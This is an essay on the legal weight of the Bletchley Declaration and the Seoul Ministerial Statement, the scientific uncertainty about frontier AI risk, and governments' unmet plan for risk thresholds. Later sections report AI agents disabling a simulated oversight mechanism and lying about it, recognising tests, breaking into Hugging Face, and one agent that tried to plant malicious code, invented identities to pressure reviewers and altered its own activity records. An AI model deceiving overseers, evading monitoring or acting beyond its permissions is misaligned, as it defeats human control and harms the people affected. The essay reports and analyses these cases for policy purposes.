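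Forteau's first report lists the indicators that courts and scholars most often use to decide whether a text is binding. They include the text's wording and title, its final clauses, the authority of the people who adopted it, the procedure each state followed at home, any monitoring or dispute mechanism, registration with the UN, and the participants' later practice. No single indicator is decisive.

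### The markers in the Bletchley and Seoul texts

Treaty drafters usually write that the parties "shall" do something or "agree" to do it. Neither word appears in the Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK government, or in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, as hosted by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. In the Declaration, countries "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". It uses "must" once, in a clause about considering safety throughout the life of an AI system, but doesn't specify who must do so. In the Statement, ministers "recognize", "plan" and "intend". "Agree" is a weaker sign than "shall" that a text is binding. Forteau cites a 2023 declaration by Guyana and Venezuela that uses "agreed" in seven paragraphs, although its legal force is at best debatable.

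States that have accepted a treaty in force are its "parties". The word appears in neither of the AI texts, though it is convenient shorthand for the governments that agreed to them. The Bletchley Declaration lists "the countries represented", and the Ministerial Statement begins "We, the Ministers of". The Commission's drafting committee similarly replaced "parties" with "participants" in its draft conclusions to keep some distance from treaty law.

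A treaty normally ends with final clauses, which set out how states join, when it takes effect, how they can leave, and how disputes over its meaning are settled. The AI declarations have no such clauses. When New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024, the British government simply added a line to the declaration's web page.

Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can bind their states by virtue of their office. A science or digital minister normally needs "full powers", a document authorising them to do so, and neither declaration mentions any. The UK's procedure also suggests that the Bletchley Declaration is not a treaty. The government informed Parliament of it in a written statement a week after the summit, whereas it would normally have had to lay a treaty requiring ratification before Parliament for 21 sitting days.

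Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat. Neither AI text provides for registration. Even if the texts were registered, that would be weak evidence that they were binding because, as Forteau notes, a registered agreement can turn out to be non-binding. In the Qatar and Bahrain case, the Court likewise gave more weight to the terms of the minutes than to how the two states handled registration.

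British ministers later described the Bletchley Declaration as "signed", which is mild evidence that it is binding. But a loose description made afterwards counts for little against the wording of the text. Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the Commission, doubts in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* that later practice can turn a non-binding agreement into a treaty at all, but thinks that states which act on such an agreement might instead create a separate obligation.

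The texts may not even qualify as non-binding *agreements* in the Commission's sense. Forteau would exclude documents in which states merely communicate positions, and Oyarzábal would exclude purely political communiqués. Much of the Bletchley Declaration states shared views, although governments also resolve in it to cooperate. The Ministerial Statement fits the category of non-binding agreements better because it includes a plan to develop proposals on risk thresholds by a set date.

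### A binding text for comparison

By contrast, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

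Signing this treaty creates only a limited duty not to defeat its purpose. States accept its full obligations later, by ratifying it. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, and the EU had ratified the Convention on 15 May. In late October 2026, the entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl), listed no other ratification and no date of entry into force.

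According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only toward the total of five, and at least four more are necessary. The Convention is binding in form, but as of late October 2026 it did not yet bind anyone.

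| Marker | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Framework Convention on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical verbs | "affirm", "resolve", "encourage" | "recognize", "plan", "intend" | "shall" |
| Who takes part | "The countries represented" | "We, the Ministers of" | "Parties" |
| How states consent | Agreement at the summit | Agreement at the summit | Signature, then ratification |
| Entry into force | No clause | No clause | Five ratifications, three by Council of Europe members |
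| Oversight | None | None | A chapter on cooperation and oversight |
| UN registration | No provision | No provision | Follows entry into force |
| Legal status | Not binding | Not binding | A treaty, but not in force by late October 2026 |

Seven of the 28 countries on the original Bletchley list have signed the Convention themselves: Canada, Israel, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine, the UK and the United States. The EU's ratification covers six more, which are EU members, but only within the EU's powers. The other fifteen, including China, India, Brazil and South Korea, have not signed.

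Even a binding treaty can leave governments a lot of choice. The Convention obliges each party to address risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the treaty's principles to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the principles. The EU will do so through the AI Act, its main law on AI, and Ukraine opted for other measures. The word "appropriate" gives governments discretion here, much as it does in the Bletchley Declaration. Unlike the Declaration, however, the Convention would require parties to address these risks once it is in force, and its oversight body could ask them what they had done.

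### Why governments chose a non-binding form

US presidents can make non-binding agreements without going through the Senate or Congress, as Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway explain in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023). These agreements traditionally escaped the domestic reporting and publication rules for binding ones, though legislation has since closed part of that gap. Forteau, citing the same article, warns that compulsory publication would endanger informal cooperation in sensitive areas. Governments published the Bletchley and Seoul texts at once, so secrecy can't have been the reason for choosing a non-binding form.

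Governments more likely chose non-binding declarations because they are quicker to agree and easier to approve. The British government announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and had an agreed text by 1 November. To ratify a treaty under the Constitution's formal procedure, an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and many other governments need a vote in parliament. The Council of Europe's Convention had only one ratification two years after it opened for signature. Oyarzábal warns that governments could use non-binding texts to get around the approval their constitutions require.

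A non-binding agreement is also easier for governments that distrust one another to join. China and the United States could both agree to the Bletchley Declaration without giving a rival a legal claim to bring against them in court. But, as Forteau notes, participants can leave a non-binding agreement at any time. They can do so without the notice period or formal withdrawal that many treaties require.

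### What legal effects could the texts still have?

Lawyers use the loose term "soft law" for non-binding texts that influence how states behave or how others read the law. According to Forteau's first report, breaking a non-binding agreement does not make a state legally responsible, so other states can't take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful. They can still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as by no longer sharing safety research with a government that has stopped sharing its own.

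The most plausible legal use of the AI texts is as evidence of what governments knew. International law already requires states to take reasonable care that activities on their territory don't cause serious harm to other states. How far that duty extends to AI is unsettled, but it depends partly on whether the harm was foreseeable. Governments acknowledged at Bletchley that frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". If a model built in one of those countries later caused a disaster abroad, its government would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. Forteau accepts that courts can take non-binding agreements into account as facts, like other evidence.

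The texts might also weaken the argument that AI safety is purely a domestic matter. Forteau asks whether a non-binding agreement on a subject takes it out of a state's exclusive jurisdiction. A government that agreed at Bletchley that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" would look inconsistent if it dismissed questions about its frontier developers as interference. This makes it easier for other governments to raise the subject, but doesn't give them a right to an answer.

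The declarations could play a limited role in interpreting treaties. The Commission has accepted that the parties to a treaty can use a non-binding agreement to show how they understand its terms, but the agreement has to reflect the views of all the parties. Only 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Ministerial Statement, far fewer than belong to the chemical or biological weapons conventions. A court could treat the statement as a sign of how some governments see the problem, but not as an authoritative reading of either convention.

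The declarations are even less likely to bind states through customary international law. A custom forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments expected their approaches to differ with national circumstances, which suggests they did not feel legally bound to a common practice. If their practice later became more uniform, a custom could form, but it would rest on that practice, and the declaration would be at most early evidence for it.

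Arguments from good faith and estoppel are also weak here. Scholars disagree about whether the legal duty of good faith covers non-binding commitments. Even if it does, the International Court of Justice has held that good faith is "not in itself a source of obligation where none would otherwise exist". Estoppel prevents a state from going back on a clear position after another state has relied on it to its detriment. The AI texts contain few positions clear enough to rely on, and it's hard to identify a state that has relied on them to its detriment. When the Inter-American Juridical Committee surveyed states in the Americas, its rapporteur reported in 2018 that none had accepted that a non-binding agreement could support a claim of estoppel, although Forteau reads some of the answers as less categorical.

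A non-binding text can also become law when governments write its content into a binding instrument. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, was a political agreement, but the UN Security Council annexed it to Resolution 2231. Governments could similarly write definitions or risk thresholds from the AI summits into a treaty or national law. The Council of Europe's Convention is not an example of this, because work on it began before the Bletchley summit and its subject is human rights and democracy. The wording of the AI texts limits what could become law this way, since a treaty that repeated "as appropriate" would bind governments to very little.

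### Duties that already exist

Paragraph 1.3 of the Ministerial Statement comes closest to binding law, because it refers to obligations that states already have. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk by giving "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They affirmed the importance of acting consistently with international law, and named the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and human rights law.

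Both conventions ban the development and production of these weapons and require each party to prohibit such activity on its own territory. Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) obliges all states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt and enforce effective laws against such attempts. These duties do not depend on the Seoul summit. Santalova reports that members of the Commission said in 2026 that a non-binding agreement can refer to existing obligations without creating new ones.

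Ministers added the words "in accordance with each state's obligations" because the states at Seoul did not all have the same obligations. Israel, for instance, agreed to the statement but at the time had signed and not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. Resolution 1540, by contrast, binds every UN member.

None of these three instruments mentions AI, and it is unsettled what they require of a government whose companies build general-purpose models. A state would clearly be in breach if it knowingly helped a terrorist group use a model to make a nerve agent, but it is much less clear whether it would be in breach for failing to make developers test, before release, whether their models could help make one. The Ministerial Statement does not settle this, but a government that agreed to it has acknowledged that AI could help someone do what these rules are meant to prevent.

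## What do the governments say they do not know about frontier AI?

At Bletchley and Seoul, governments warned that frontier AI could cause great harm, and conceded in the same texts that they did not understand it well. The table compares these warnings and admissions, using the UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration and The World and Japan Database's text of the Seoul Ministerial Statement.

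| Text | What governments said they did not know | What they asserted all the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Capabilities are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict" | There is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Bletchley | AI has a "rapid and uncertain rate of change" | Understanding the risks, and how to address them, is "especially urgent" |
| Ministerial, 1.4 | Governments need more data on models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning models that can pursue goals by themselves | Models that evade human oversight could pose severe risks, and preventing their misuse or misalignment is a "necessity" |
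| Ministerial, W3 | Governments need more data on "certain risks" | They also need "proactive measures" on capabilities that could result in severe risks |

The governments' warnings about frontier AI conflict less with their admitted ignorance than they seem to, because that ignorance is part of the reason for concern. The Bletchley Declaration says the risks arise "in part because" nobody fully understands what the models can do. If developers can't predict a model's abilities, they can't rule out a dangerous one. This shows only that harm is possible, and the governments kept to words like "may", "could" and "potential".

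Ministers at Seoul were more specific, naming ways a model might escape oversight, such as deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying itself without permission. They asked for data "at the same time as" they accepted the need for prevention, so they did not make prevention wait for the data. However, they wanted measures to be "empirically grounded" as well as proactive, and these aims conflict when the harm has not happened yet. Ministers did not say how much evidence would be enough, so governments that disagree about how soon to act can each cite paragraph W3 in support.

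### What the texts leave out

The governments gave no estimate in either text, even a rough one, of how likely a catastrophe is. They also did not say whether cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control worried them most.

The Bletchley governments also gave no dates. They assumed that capabilities would "continue to increase", but did not say how fast, or whether growth might stop. They left out the long term, and did not say what they meant by a catastrophe, whether society could recover from one, or what might happen if people gradually handed over more decisions to AI.

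Governments cannot easily decide how much a precaution is worth without some idea of how likely the harm is. Scientists had no estimate to offer, and 28 countries would have struggled to agree on one. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), there was no agreed method for assessing the likelihood of loss of control or for judging when the relevant capabilities might arrive.

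### The International AI Safety Report

That interim report was the first product of a shared scientific assessment, the governments' main remedy for what they do not know. Leaders at Bletchley had asked for an evidence base to inform decisions about general-purpose AI. The resulting series, the International AI Safety Report, is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal.

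The interim version was out by the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025, just before the French summit, as ministers had hoped. That October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field moved too quickly for one report a year, so they published a shorter "key update". The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) introduces another, from November, on technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition followed in February 2026.

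More than 100 experts contributed to that edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives only technical feedback on drafts. Bengio and the writers have full discretion over the content. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also review drafts.

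The panel list in the 2026 edition names 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It includes China, which agreed to none of the Seoul texts. It also includes every country that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration or the Ministerial Statement except the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Scientists at American universities still serve as writers and senior advisers. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gave the number of countries as 30 in October 2025, as did *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) in November. One country seems to have dropped out since then, but the 2026 list is introduced by the word "including" and may be incomplete.

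Where experts disagree, the report describes the competing views and tries to identify the assumption behind the disagreement. For example, it traces the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will use them. It doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view. Most chapters also list "evidence gaps", which show what nobody has measured.

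According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any contributor or any government. Its findings are therefore not admissions by governments.

The report also makes no specific policy recommendations, and states that covering a risk doesn't imply that it is likely or requires action. This probably makes it easier for governments with very different policies to nominate people to the same panel. A minister who learns from the report that safety tests are unreliable must still decide without its advice whether to require them.

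### Loss of control

In 2024, AI experts broadly agreed that the systems they knew of were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control, but they disagreed about future systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes the probability of loss of control as "particularly contested" compared with other risks. It asks for more evidence from independent evaluators, because companies have a financial interest in the results of tests on their own models.

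In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues defined loss of control strictly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the capability to undermine control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered research published before December 2025 and concluded that systems at that point lacked the necessary capabilities, but it also described early signs of them. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about this. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* quotes the chair as saying that several concerns "were only theoretical until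 this year".

Experts still disagreed about the danger. Some considered human extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never acquire the capabilities to cause it, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Nobody knew whether the behaviour in these experiments would also appear in more capable systems, or at what point it would justify mandatory safeguards.

The timing was just as uncertain. The 2026 edition includes four OECD scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI can do some tasks that take people hours, but not reliably. If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant. If it continues, AI completes many professional projects that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work. The OECD considered all four plausible, which suggests that governments could conclude little from an "uncertain rate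 of change".

### Biological misuse

Scientists were more certain about the information models can provide than about what a would-be attacker could do with it. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

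Experts disagree mainly about how much information matters. An attacker also has to obtain equipment and controlled materials and carry out difficult procedures, and some think these obstacles would still stop most novices. Others argue that AI lowers the barrier because it can give tailored advice when an experiment fails. Experts also debate whether AI mostly helps beginners or makes skilled people more efficient.

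Researchers try to settle such questions with "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and soon out of date. In a later study, models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks.

Researchers use harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, partly because a realistic experiment might breach national security law or the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Ministers at Seoul named these treaties as a protection against misuse, but the treaties also make it harder to find out how much protection the world needs.

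### Cyber misuse

The evidence on cyberattacks is the strongest of the three. By the end of 2025, criminals and state-backed groups were clearly using AI in real operations. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of an intrusion.

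It was much less clear how AI had affected the overall number or severity of attacks. A rise in reported attacks might be due to AI or to better detection. Bengio and colleagues also left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, since a software owner can use the same tool to find a flaw before an attacker does. They added that nobody had yet reported a real attack that AI carried out alone from start to finish.

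### Should governments act before the evidence is in?

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench useless or harmful rules, while those that wait may leave people unprotected.

The best argument for waiting to regulate is that governments are likely to regulate the wrong thing if they can't yet describe the danger precisely. For example, some existing rules apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power when it is used, so the amount used in training may no longer show which models are most capable.

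Early rules can also harm the people they are supposed to protect. If a model refuses all questions about hacking, security teams lose a tool, while attackers can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. Tight limits on biological AI tools would immediately hinder medical research, and nobody can measure how much they would reduce risk. Supporters of waiting can also cite the AI systems of 2024. If experts were right that those systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, strict rules to prevent it would have created burdens while adding very little safety.

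One reason to act early is that some mistakes are permanent. A developer can't recall an open-weight model after releasing it, whereas governments can repeal a bad law, though not always easily. By definition, people might never recover from a severe loss of control. Major laws also usually take years to draft and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. In 2026 a UN scientific panel warned that clear evidence may arrive too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

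Waiting also may not produce the evidence, because developers keep much of what they know confidential. If a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in the test shows less about how it will behave in use. Waiting won't remove the legal limits on realistic weapons experiments either.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether good evidence will arrive before serious harm does, and on which kind of mistake is easier to undo. The answers vary by measure. Requirements to test models, report incidents and disclose results are fairly easy to revise, and they produce the evidence that both sides want, so the case for adopting them early is strong. The case is weaker for broad restrictions on cybersecurity or biology tools, which would certainly hinder defenders and researchers but have uncertain benefits. For strict limits on developing more capable models, the answer depends mostly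 on how likely one thinks a severe loss of control is, which experts disagree about. Ministers at Seoul also planned to define risk thresholds in advance, which would let governments prepare a response before they knew whether they would need it.

### Have the events of 2026 reduced the uncertainty?

In 2023, it was an open question whether AI agents would act against people's intentions in the real world as well as in experiments. The events of 2026 largely settled it. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

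The UK's AI Security Institute saw related behaviour in its own tests that summer, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026). Agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity evaluation. The institute recorded 19 such incidents, 17 involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

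In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It researched the project's human reviewers, invented several online identities to put pressure on them, and altered records of its earlier activity when someone questioned the code. A reviewer noticed the code and rejected it.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the test conditions differed from those of ordinary use. It thought its test design had contributed to the behaviour, but said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

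These events don't show how likely a severe loss of control is. After the Hugging Face break-in, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system. These are essentially the three conditions from the 2026 edition. But *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines loss of control more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. People did stop these agents, so the incident does not meet the stricter definition. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable.

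The panel gave two explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity, a problem they know how to fix. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. If so, better security would contain the problem for a while without removing its cause.

Events in 2026 made the February report partly out of date on cyber misuse within months. In September, Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that uncontrolled agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks". There is now little doubt that AI can launch such attacks, but it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

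The risk of biological misuse has become more worrying but not much clearer. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) noted that several developers' evaluations "no longer rule out 'high' biological misuse risks". The evaluations are therefore less reassuring than before, but they don't show that anyone is closer to making a weapon. The document also describes rapid growth in models' scientific capabilities, which is evidence against the OECD scenario in which progress stalls after 2025.

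Governments therefore know more than they did in 2023 about what AI systems can do, but not much more about how likely the worst outcomes are or when they might happen. They may be worse off in one respect, because models that recognise tests make evaluations harder to trust. Even specialists still find capabilities hard to predict. The UK institute designed its own evaluation and chose the settings, yet the agents' behaviour went further than it expected.

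## Did governments agree on the risk thresholds they planned at Seoul?

Governments did not agree on the thresholds. At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU planned to develop proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk before the French summit of February 2025, but there is no public record of a joint proposal. As of December 2026, no group of states appears to have adopted a common limit on the risk it would accept from frontier AI, or a common test result at which a model would need more safeguards. The EU has a threshold for its member states, but it measures computing power, and EU legislators had settled it before the Seoul summit.

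### What the ministers planned

The plan in paragraph W3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement covered the level at which risk becomes severe without safeguards and the capabilities that could create such a risk. The UK government called the plan a first step in a wider push for global standards on specific AI risks.

Earlier in the statement, ministers named two such capabilities: "meaningfully assist[ing]" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. For evasion, they also counted a model's "propensity", meaning what it tends to do. They did not name cyberattacks, although AI developers often set thresholds for them.

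To turn these descriptions into thresholds, governments would have had to choose a test and decide which result was too high. A chemistry textbook could give some help to a poisoner, so a tester would need to know how much help is "meaningful".

Crossing the planned threshold would not necessarily have stopped a developer either. If a risk was severe only without safeguards, the developer could add them and continue. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wanted stricter limits. During the summit, Computer Weekly published her call for international agreement on "red lines" where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous.

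### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

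A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, so developers can run an evaluation to check whether a model has reached it, without estimating how often people will be harmed.

The difference is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented for illustration. Suppose that governments adopt both kinds of threshold for biological weapons:

- **Risk threshold:** a model must not add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.
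- **Capability threshold:** a model needs extra safeguards if novices who use it succeed at a harmless stand-in laboratory task at least twice as often as novices who use only the internet.

Testers then run a trial in which 10% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 30% succeed with the model. The model has tripled the success rate, so it crosses the capability threshold. To find out whether it also crosses the risk threshold, the testers need to know how many people attempt an attack each year and how often they succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model, and the model triples this chance too.

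| | 20 attempts a year | 2 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability without the model | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Yearly probability with the model | 3 in 5,000 | 3 in 50,000 |
| Probability the model adds | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Capability threshold | Crossed | Crossed |
| Risk threshold | Crossed | Not crossed |

The trial result is the same in both columns, but the added risk differs by a factor of ten. This makes a risk threshold hard to apply, because nobody knows the true number of attempts or their chance of success, and a novice who manages a harmless task may still fail at a dangerous one.

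The capability threshold is easier to apply, but it doesn't specify how much risk governments are accepting. A model that exactly doubles the success rate would add 1 in 5,000 to the yearly probability if there are 20 attempts a year, and 1 in 50,000 if there are two.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and then estimate how capable a model can be before the risk exceeds that level. In the illustration, with 20 attempts a year, the model would reach the risk limit when it raised the success rate by half. With two attempts a year, it could raise the rate sixfold before reaching the same limit.

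Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies, for now, base decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They still see value in setting a risk threshold beforehand, since a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to argue that its risk is acceptable. However, a company that must stay under a numerical limit also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk society should accept.

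### What governments had produced by the deadline

The main follow-up to the Seoul plan was a study by the OECD and its partners. The OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* opened in late July 2024, two months after the summit, and cited the Seoul promise as one reason for the work. It asked which kinds of threshold would be useful, how governments could set them, and what should happen when a system exceeds one, but only 45 people took part.

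A survey of experts followed in September and October. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 166 of the 379 people invited took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold (1.56). They strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42).

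The experts also opposed having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), and many wanted different thresholds for different harms. They disagreed most about whether to define some thresholds by the computing power used in training. In the public consultation, 26 participants thought compute thresholds should only complement other kinds of threshold.

The survey was useful groundwork, but none of its thirteen questions was about the level at which governments should set a threshold. Schuett and colleagues also didn't directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have implied that thresholds were. Their full paper came out in August 2025, six months after the French summit.

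On 7 February 2025, just before the summit's main meetings, the OECD and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session on risk thresholds near Paris. The programme, the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentions the ambition that 27 countries and the EU had agreed at Seoul. It lists speakers from AI companies, research groups, the EU's AI Office, the UK institute and the nuclear and aviation fields. It lists no ministers or government proposal.

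The organisers' account of the session, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, ends with open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what to do when a model crosses one. The organisers wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process". Governments might have exchanged proposals in private, which the wording of paragraph W3 would allow. But this session would have been an obvious place to discuss any joint proposal, so governments very probably missed their target.

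### Has any group of states adopted a common threshold since?

The EU's AI Act comes closest, with a binding threshold that many states share. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack.

The threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to training compute, not to risk or capability. Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as a "very imperfect proxy for risk", useful mainly for picking out models that need a closer look. The Seoul parties also didn't all use the same number. In 2024 the United States used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ operations, in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

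Researchers outside government continued to propose ways of setting thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. The two capabilities ministers named at Seoul don't meet this standard, since evaluators could easily disagree about what counts as meaningful help.

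In September 2025 a group of experts and public figures urged governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The group gave examples of what to prohibit but left the choice to governments. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* criticised this as avoiding the hard part. The criticism is partly fair, but a private group could not have set the limits for governments.

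Statements from late 2026 suggest that the work was still unfinished:

- In September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries asked UN members to consider a body that would convene states when AI crosses "agreed-upon thresholds", as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), but did not propose any thresholds.
- The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).
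- In November, nine governments and nine companies committed to establishing a common framework for evaluation and risk management in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), again without a threshold.
- In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for a conversation about "whether the most dangerous AI capabilities should be placed off-limits".

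### Who sets thresholds in practice?

AI companies mostly set the risk thresholds themselves, in their own safety frameworks. Experts in the OECD survey rejected this arrangement most strongly.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that American bills on frontier AI define catastrophic risk by death tolls of more than 50 to 100 people and damage of more than $1 billion. The EU uses a broader definition that includes disruption to infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. A death toll specifies only the severity part of a risk threshold. Without a maximum probability as well, a company can't know how much risk of such an event is acceptable.

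The US federal government has preferred voluntary arrangements. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the document as a path towards self-regulation. Critics of self-regulation could describe it in much the same way.

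### Why haven't governments agreed?

The most common explanation is technical. At the February 2025 session, participants pointed out that frontier models are new, change constantly and have many uses, and that little data exists on past incidents. Aircraft engineers can estimate very small probabilities partly from how often components fail, but nobody has comparable data on how often a language model contributes to a weapons attack. Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

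These difficulties are a good reason not to have a precise numerical risk threshold shared between governments, but a weaker reason not to have a shared capability threshold. According to the OECD, developers already set capability thresholds for a similar group of risks: biological and other unconventional weapons, cybersecurity, and autonomy. Governments could have proposed a provisional capability threshold and revised it as the science improved. But evaluations are far from perfect, and a threshold is less useful if a model can recognise the test and behave differently.

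Thresholds also depend on values. Governments have to weigh harm against benefits, decide how much companies should spend to reduce risk, and choose how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. A country that expects to profit from its own AI industry may accept more risk than one that only buys the products. Companies have interests too. In the survey, experts from outside the private sector tended to favour basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while private-sector experts were on average slightly against it (−0.08). Such disagreements could have led governments to reject a proposal, but they don't explain why governments apparently never produced one.

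Politics has become a serious obstacle. In a speech to the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China never agreed to the Seoul plan. Other governments could adopt a threshold without the US or China, but it would affect few leading developers unless those governments applied it to models that foreign companies offer in their markets, as the EU does.

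However, American opposition can't be the main reason for the missed deadline. Trump took office only three weeks before the French summit, and the administration in office for the eight months before that had agreed to the plan. A simpler explanation for that period is that nobody was assigned to write the proposals. Ministers named no lead government or drafting body in paragraph W3, and the OECD's survey of experts began only when almost half the available time had passed.

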